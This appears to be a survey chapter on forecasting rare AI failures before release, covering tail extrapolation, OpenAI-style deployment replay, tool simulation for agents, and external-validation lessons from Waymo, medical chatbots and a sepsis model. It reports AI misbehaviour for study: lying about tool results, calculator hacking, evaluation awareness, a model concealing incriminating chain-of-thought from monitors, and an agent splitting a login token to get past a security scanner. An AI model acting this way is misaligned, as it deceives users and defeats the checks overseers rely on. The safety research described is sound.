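### Where the errors come from

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of a worst-query forecast into noise, curvature and the effect of missing input types.

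The forecast would still be noisy even if the scores followed a perfectly straight line, because the ten highest scores in any one test depend partly on luck and extending the line magnifies their errors. For example, the assistant's line puts the worst of 60,000 requests, 20 times the size of its test, at 1.1%. Based on Schwarzer and Niekum's figures for a deployment of about that relative size, a typical error would lower the forecast to 0.04% or raise it to 8%.

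On average, the noise pushes forecasts upwards. If the tail is straight and the deployment is 20 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst query expected in a deployment 2.8 times larger than the real one. If the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, that factor rises to 4.6. This bias may partly explain why the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time in the experiments on dangerous substances. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias but not the random variation.

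*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) suggests that overestimates may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risk, because an underestimate can hide a real failure. Schwarzer and Niekum reply to this kind of argument that the size of the overestimate depends on the shape of the tail, so it is not a reliable safety margin. They would rather start with an accurate forecast and deliberately add a margin, so that other people can see how large it is.

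Curvature means the true tail bends away from the line. The forecast is too low if risk rises faster than the line among the rarest queries and too high if it levels off, and both errors occur in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum computed five scores on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that forecasts were too high on average for four of them.

Whether forecasts are too low or too high can also depend on the size of the test. One of the five scores was the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would begin its reply with an offensive word. For deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

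If a rare kind of query is much riskier than the rest and the test contains none of that kind, the line describes only the other queries and the forecast is too low.

Forecasts can be far too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, again scoring the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, it was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

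These results look worse than those for dangerous substances, but the WildChat tests were smaller, and the factors come from whichever deployment size gave each model the worst result. The WildChat prompts also came from many people with different aims, whereas a model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions. A small sample of real prompts is probably more likely to leave out an important type.

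### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a developer can also improve the forecast by changing the model. Their training method repeatedly splits a large collection of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. It uses the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

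A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the squared prediction error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve predictability by raising an input's risk.

They tested it on a password game, in which a language model has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Each test set had 44 prompts that tried to extract the password, and each deployment set had 891. About 1 prompt in 300 was a much stronger attack, so a test set usually contained none and a deployment set usually contained at least one.

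Training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. A typical forecast went from being off by a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8. Training the model only to leak less often, or correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

The other main experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve the agent's performance cut it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training.

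Both settings were artificial, and Schwarzer and Niekum built them so that the original forecasts would usually be too low. On real toxic prompts, their first training runs damaged the models so badly that most replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. After a gentler version of the training, the model answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts and 4.4 in the password game, roughly halving the typical error.

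The method has other limits. The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. For language models, the risk score covered only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could in principle lower its score by misbehaving later in the reply instead. In the password game, they checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model before training and another 8,064 after. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

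Training also requires a deployment-sized collection of inputs. A developer that has one can already measure risks at that scale, so the method is most useful to a developer that will later need many forecasts from small tests. The evidence so far covers only kinds of input present in training.

### Types of input that the test does not contain

No method of extrapolation can predict how often a type of input will cause failures if the test contains no such inputs and the model's behaviour on other inputs reveals little about them. Suppose some parents give the assistant their child's weight in pounds without stating the unit. The assistant reads the number as kilograms and recommends about twice the right dose of medicine. If such questions make up 1 request in 100,000, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none. At launch the assistant would receive about 100 of them a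 day. If half led to dangerous answers, the daily total of such answers would be about 63 instead of the 13 that the line predicts.

Even if the developer fit the line to more scores or used a different curve, the forecast would still leave out those 50 answers. By the rule of three, the test would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one question about weight in pounds.

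Comparing the test prompts with real requests may not reveal the gap either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. This is because a few very risky requests among millions can determine the worst-query risk while hardly affecting the comparison.

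The developer can adjust the forecast if there is a known limit on how much public use differs from the test. If requests at every high level of risk are at most three times as common in public use as in the test, the developer can forecast for 30 million requests a day instead of 10 million. This raises the assistant's worst-query risk from 16% to 22%. But a test that contains no examples of a type of request provides no evidence for such a limit.

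Direct estimates of rare failures also depend on the inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes its probabilities as reference measures for prompts from a chosen source, not as estimates of how common failures are in deployment.

Once the developer knows about a risky type of request, it can write test prompts of that type and measure how often the system fails on them. It can then multiply that rate by the number of such requests it expects and add the result to the forecast. The developer needs evidence about what people actually ask to find the type and estimate how common it is.

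## Replay real use to predict behaviour after release

Once people are using a product, its developer can replay their recorded requests with only the planned change, such as a new model, and see how the product responds. Because the requests come from real users, the test can include kinds that the developer would never have written. Driverless car companies used this approach before chatbot companies did.

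### What would have happened without the safety driver

Driverless cars usually begin testing with a trained person in the driver's seat who takes over when something looks dangerous, so the crash record understates how often the car would crash on its own. To address this, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened after each takeover of a Waymo car if the person had not intervened.

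The simulation started from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and ran the car's own software on the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car's path crossed the recorded path of another vehicle, Schwall and colleagues did not automatically count a collision, because the other driver might have reacted. They replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. For example, suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, so the vehicle behind would drive into it if it followed its recorded path.

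Their data cover 6.1 million miles with a safety driver around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. They counted 47 contacts with other road users, 18 real and 29 simulated, including some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Eight contacts were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of these happened only in simulation. More than 99.9% of the safety drivers' takeovers led to no contact when simulated.

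Forty-six of the 47 contacts came from the supervised miles, about one per 133,000 miles. At that rate, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact, and they produced one. This comparison is a very weak check on the forecast, partly because Waymo extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that collision. The data also contain no crashes likely to cause severe injuries, and 6.1 million miles are too few to estimate how often those would happen.

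The simulations used the software version that was running at the time of each takeover. A newer version would probably have had fewer collisions, but Waymo's engineers had improved it by studying those same takeovers, so the result would have made the software look safer than it was.

The forecast also depends on assumptions about how other people react. In one simulated crash, a driver on the wrong side of the road hit the Waymo car head-on because the researchers assumed the driver was too impaired or tired to react. Their model gave one reaction for each situation, but real drivers vary, so on the road some simulated collisions might not have happened and some near misses might have been collisions.

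### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses a similar method, called deployment simulation, to forecast how a new language model will behave. It keeps the recorded conversation and replaces the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. **Sample real conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent use of the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes everything after it.
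2. **Generate new answers.** The new model answers the last message in each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those in the product.
3. **Look for new kinds of misbehaviour.** An automated audit searches the answers for problems that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. **Estimate the rates.** The developer adds any new problems to the list, fixes the instructions for the language model that judges the answers, and measures how often each problem occurs. These rates are the forecast.
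5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the same judge with the same instructions measures the rates in real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user of the advice assistant asks how much paracetamol to give a child, gets an answer, and then writes "she weighs 40". The prefix ends there. The developer deletes the current version's reply, has the new version write its own, and checks whether the dose is safe.

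Replaying a conversation this way simulates only one new answer. The earlier answers come from the old model, and the user never responds to the new one. If the new model tends to lead people into riskier conversations over several messages, the simulation will not show it. OpenAI's researchers also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

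### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each from conversations with an earlier model.

The conversations came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

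They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved material that OpenAI prohibits, such as hateful content, or responses that could harm a vulnerable user, such as encouraging a delusion. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or poor conduct by the model, such as claiming to have finished a task when it had not.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, which the main results use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

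They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI calls challenging prompts. If a new model does worse on these prompts than the last one, the method predicts that the misbehaviour will become more common. The other assumes that each rate of misbehaviour will stay the same as for the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

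The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a problem would become more or less common. When the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was correct in 84% of cases with changes that large.

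Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. Neither model failed on any of those prompts, so they gave no prediction, which the researchers scored as wrong. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10. This reduces the simulation's lead in accuracy from 38 percentage points (92% against 54%) to 20, though it still has the advantage of making predictions where the challenging prompts gave none.

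The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across the 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

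This correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so any prediction that reflects which ones are common will have a high correlation with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 if we assume that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

The table shows three kinds of misbehaviour for which the simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did, followed by three for which it did not. All figures are per 100,000 answers.

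| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

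The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21. A developer relying on this forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

The simulation was closer than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures, and by that measure the simulation was no better overall (p = 0.66, when a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement). Three kinds of misbehaviour account for over 90% of the difference in total score, so the overall result is weak evidence about the other 17. The false statements and calculator hacking counted against the simulation,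 and lying about tools counted in its favour.

The result was also sensitive to a copying error. The registered version gave GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was. With the error, p was 0.20. The researchers found and corrected it after they had seen the outcomes, even though the correction made their own method look less good by comparison.

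They point out that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It beat the previous rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, this way of dividing the results favours the simulation, because the previous rate is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also cannot know before release which group a kind of misbehaviour will fall into.

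The comparison with challenging prompts was more favourable to the simulation, which gave better estimates for 6 of the 9 kinds of prohibited content the prompts covered (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmed, because they had corrected a mistake in the rival method after seeing the outcomes.

The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of prohibited or harmful content, too high for two and exactly right for one. A developer that used it to decide whether to release the model would have expected less of most kinds than people received.

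The same judge measured both the forecast and the real rates. If it wrongly flags 5 harmless answers in every 100,000, those 5 appear in both figures and make them agree more closely. Agreement therefore shows that the simulation can predict the rates the judge will measure after release, but not that those rates are correct.

The search for new problems has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period they studied. When they later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the problem. But calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour in that model, so this result is only weak evidence that the audit would find a rare one.

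### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce the product faithfully, or because people's conversations change after the release. The researchers separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own conversations. They then had three rates for each kind of misbehaviour: GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast), GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use. The error splits into two factors:

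forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / real rate)

The first factor is the prefix error, which comes from using old conversations while keeping the model and the simulation the same. The second is the environment error, which comes from the simulation while the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. These errors can offset each other. If using old conversations doubles the forecast and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

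Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and real use. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed it.

Prefix error is hard to measure before release because the new conversations do not exist yet. But a developer can roughly estimate the environment error in advance by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0, so the simulation underestimated the rate by about a third. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion would have given about 54, much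 closer to the real rate of 63.4.

This correction assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally, which is not always true. For sexual content, the correction would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

The prefix error was small partly because the models were closely related and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between one model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers took prefixes from a long period, and they now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

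### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to reason that it is in one. Replaying real conversations should reduce evaluation awareness, because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer. The percentages in the table come from *Predicting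 LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

The model mostly recognised conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

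These results suggest that replayed conversations look much more like real use than conventional tests do. However, the experiment could not show whether a model notices that earlier answers do not sound like its own, because it replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a forecast, a different model wrote the earlier answers, so the new model might notice the difference.

### Agents that use tools

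Replay becomes harder when the model can act. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times during one task. By the time a developer replays the task, the files and websites may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the damage the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI's researchers instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each task, a judge saw a real ending and a simulated ending and had to say which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time, but at first the judge chose it only 11.6% of the time.

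The researchers then gave the tool simulator four kinds of help: the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. When the simulator had all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

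The judge was itself a version of GPT-5.4. The researchers tuned the simulator's instructions against it over eight rounds, while also trying to improve the judge. A different judge might detect signs that this one missed.

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its safety report for GPT-5.6 gives separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of that model on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a 53% drop, though with so few cases the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

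Evaluation awareness was higher in this simulation than in the earlier chat experiment. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. OpenAI notes that the comparison with the original tasks is not fair, because several models had produced them. But Sol and Astra faced the same simulated conditions, so at least part of the increase must come from Astra itself. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism test, in which a judge chose Astra's simulated ending over the real one 42.6% of the time. Outside evaluators at Apollo Research found much higher rates of evaluation awareness in their own tests of Astra, from 41% to 51% depending on how long they let it reason, so replay may still have reduced it.

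If Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, the drop in serious misbehaviour would not carry over to real use. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed such suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check works only if a suspicious model writes its suspicion down. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The monitor judges misbehaviour largely by reading the chain of thought, so some of the drop could be misbehaviour it missed.

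Long tasks also make behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. When a security scanner blocked it from using a login token, it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later so that the scanner would not recognise it. Earlier models had usually stopped at similar barriers.

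A replay based on an earlier model's work would have no record of what lay beyond the barrier, so the tool simulator would have to invent it. The original record is least useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added new safeguards, and replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged all of what the safeguards missed to be minor. But the model did not always repeat its original action, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour may therefore mean only that the model happened to act differently that time.

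### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has recordings of its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat these forecasts directly. A new company also has no recordings before its first launch. Both could use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the real rates. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

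In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although they were more than a year older than the model. Old conversations can therefore expose a new problem if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

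WildChat is a poor guide to how models behave when they use tools or carry out long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents' work, they report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest, but they report an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight that includes those six. These figures cannot both be ordinary averages of the same errors, so a few extreme errors may account for the 37-fold difference.

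Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. In the three-model experiment, the average error for deception and similar problems rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the judge did not have the chain of thought, though this difference could have been due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty worsened most.

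Public conversations are useful mainly because anyone can run the same ones through different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of those models also appear in a ranking made with Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

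Ordinary conversations might reveal something about a model's tendency towards serious misbehaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine both rankings. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Only OpenAI can check the WildChat forecasts against ChatGPT's real rates. Other developers could compare WildChat forecasts for their own models with those models' real rates, which would show whether the forecasts are as accurate for products that WildChat's conversations did not come from.

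### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

Replay can show only what happens in the replayed conversations. A million replays would probably miss a one-in-10-million failure, and the developer would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI does not expect its method, as tested, to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Forecasts are rough even for failures well above that rate. For example, the forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000 answers, or two or three answers in a sample of 200,000.

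The advice assistant's developer could replay all 300,000 requests from a 30-day pilot with a new version. If the replay produced no dangerous answers, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 100,000, or 100 dangerous answers a day at launch. That limit is a hundred times lower than the one from 3,000 test prompts with no dangerous answers. But the replay, like the pilot, would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests.

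The developer can learn more from the same recordings by replaying the risky ones more often and then reweighting the results, as Pinterest does when it samples content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends this kind of sampling for future versions of the method. The developer could also measure the elicitation probabilities of the recorded requests and extrapolate from the highest ones. The extrapolation would then be based on requests that people really made, which removes one of the main doubts about extrapolating from prompts written by testers.

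Predictions from replay depend on what the recordings contain. A set of 300,000 requests from the public would probably include a question that gives a child's weight in pounds. But the pilot's requests come from the company's staff, and if few of them have young children, the recordings may contain no such question, however many times they are replayed.

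## Adjust for different users, places and attackers

Most requests in the advice assistant's pilot come from staff, but most requests after launch will come from strangers. If the developer knows how often the assistant fails for different kinds of people, it can estimate the effect of this change by reweighting. It keeps each group's failure rate from the pilot and replaces the pilot's mix of groups with the mix it expects at launch:

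overall failure rate = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of requests × the group's failure rate)

Suppose the developer counts misleading answers, which leave the user with a wrong idea of what to do. These are far more common than the dangerous answers in the earlier examples. Trained users, who know what details to include in a question, get one misleading answer per 10,000 requests, while novices get one per 1,000.

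| Group | Failure rate | Share of pilot | Failures a day in pilot | Share of launch | Failures a day at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained users | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 30% | 300 |
| Novices | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 70% | 7,000 |
| Everyone | 1.45, then 7.3 per 10,000 | 100% | 1.45 | 100% | 7,300 |

Multiplying the pilot's overall rate by the launch volume would give 1,450 misleading answers a day. The reweighted forecast is five times higher, even though the assistant is no worse for either group than in the pilot.

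The forecast now depends almost entirely on novices, who receive 96% of the misleading answers at launch but sent only 5% of the pilot's requests. In a 30-day pilot they would send 15,000 requests and get about 15 misleading answers. With a count that small, their true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.6 per 1,000, so the daily total at launch could be between about 4,200 and 11,800. An error in the user shares would matter less. If novices sent 50% of requests instead of 70%, the daily total would be 5,500. The developer would probably gain more by recruiting more novices to the pilot than by refining its market research.

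Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. But the pilot's novices are new employees, who can ask a colleague when an answer seems odd. The public's novices will include people who are ill, in a hurry or writing in a second language, and the assistant may fail them more often. Dividing users into smaller groups makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer requests in each group. Rates can also change over time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between test and deployment, but not for later changes. In replayed conversations, the same weakness appears as prefix error.

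If a group is absent from the pilot, the developer has no rate to reweight. Suppose 10% of launch requests will be in Portuguese, which nobody used in the pilot. Those million requests a day would produce 100 misleading answers at the trained users' rate, but 10,000 if the rate were 1 in 100. The developer could recruit Portuguese speakers for a test. If they sent 3,000 typical requests and got no misleading answers, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 1,000 misleading answers a day. The developer could also leave Portuguese out of the first launch. If it does neither, it should publish the wide range and say that it is a guess. The developer does know what is missing here, unlike with the unknown types of input that make extrapolation fail.

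Lin and colleagues argue that the users and conditions in an evaluation are part of the claim it supports. On that view, "1.45 misleading answers per 10,000 requests" is incomplete without "from a group that was 95% trained staff".

### The same models with and without people

A test that doesn't involve users can miss most of the failures they will experience. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader of each scenario should consider.

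Bean and colleagues then assigned people at random to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

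| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used other sources were better at naming a relevant condition than people who used a language model. The two groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care.

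The size of the gap depends on how failure is defined. The models alone missed every relevant condition in about 5% of cases, while people using them did so in more than 65%, about 13 times as often. The models alone chose the wrong level of care in about 44% of cases, and people using them did so in at least 56%, about 1.3 times as often. A developer forecasting injuries should probably give more weight to the level-of-care comparison, because the level of care determines whether somebody gets treatment in time.

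The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that people gave incomplete information at the start of 16, adding more later in seven of those. When a model did mention a relevant condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct.

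Some of the inconsistency came from the models. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Replaying real conversations would capture the incomplete questions but not what people did after reading the answers. The advice assistant's developer would have to ask users what they decided, or run a study like this one, to find that out.

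Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people varied. Real people also did no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did well at it. Medical exam questions were no better as a guide. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

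These results come from 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a written case, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or might panic. Developers therefore can't apply the 13-fold increase directly to a current product, but it shows that the adjustment can be far too large to leave out.

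### The same model in different hospitals

Hospitals learned a similar lesson from an older kind of AI. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, based on three sites.

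An external validation tests a model on data from outside the places where its developer built and tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested one on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

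The drop also came from a change in how accuracy was measured. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in, so a model got little credit for spotting sepsis that a doctor was already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question.

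A comparison of nine hospitals gives better evidence about the effect of place, because one research team evaluated the model at all of them. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures the team gave to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very sick.

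The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the hospital with the lowest rate, 4%. The trend was less consistent at hospitals with rates in between. The AUC was 0.60 at one where 6.5% of patients had sepsis and 0.70 at one where 8.2% did. Reweighting by how ill the patients were might therefore have predicted some of the variation, but probably not all of it.

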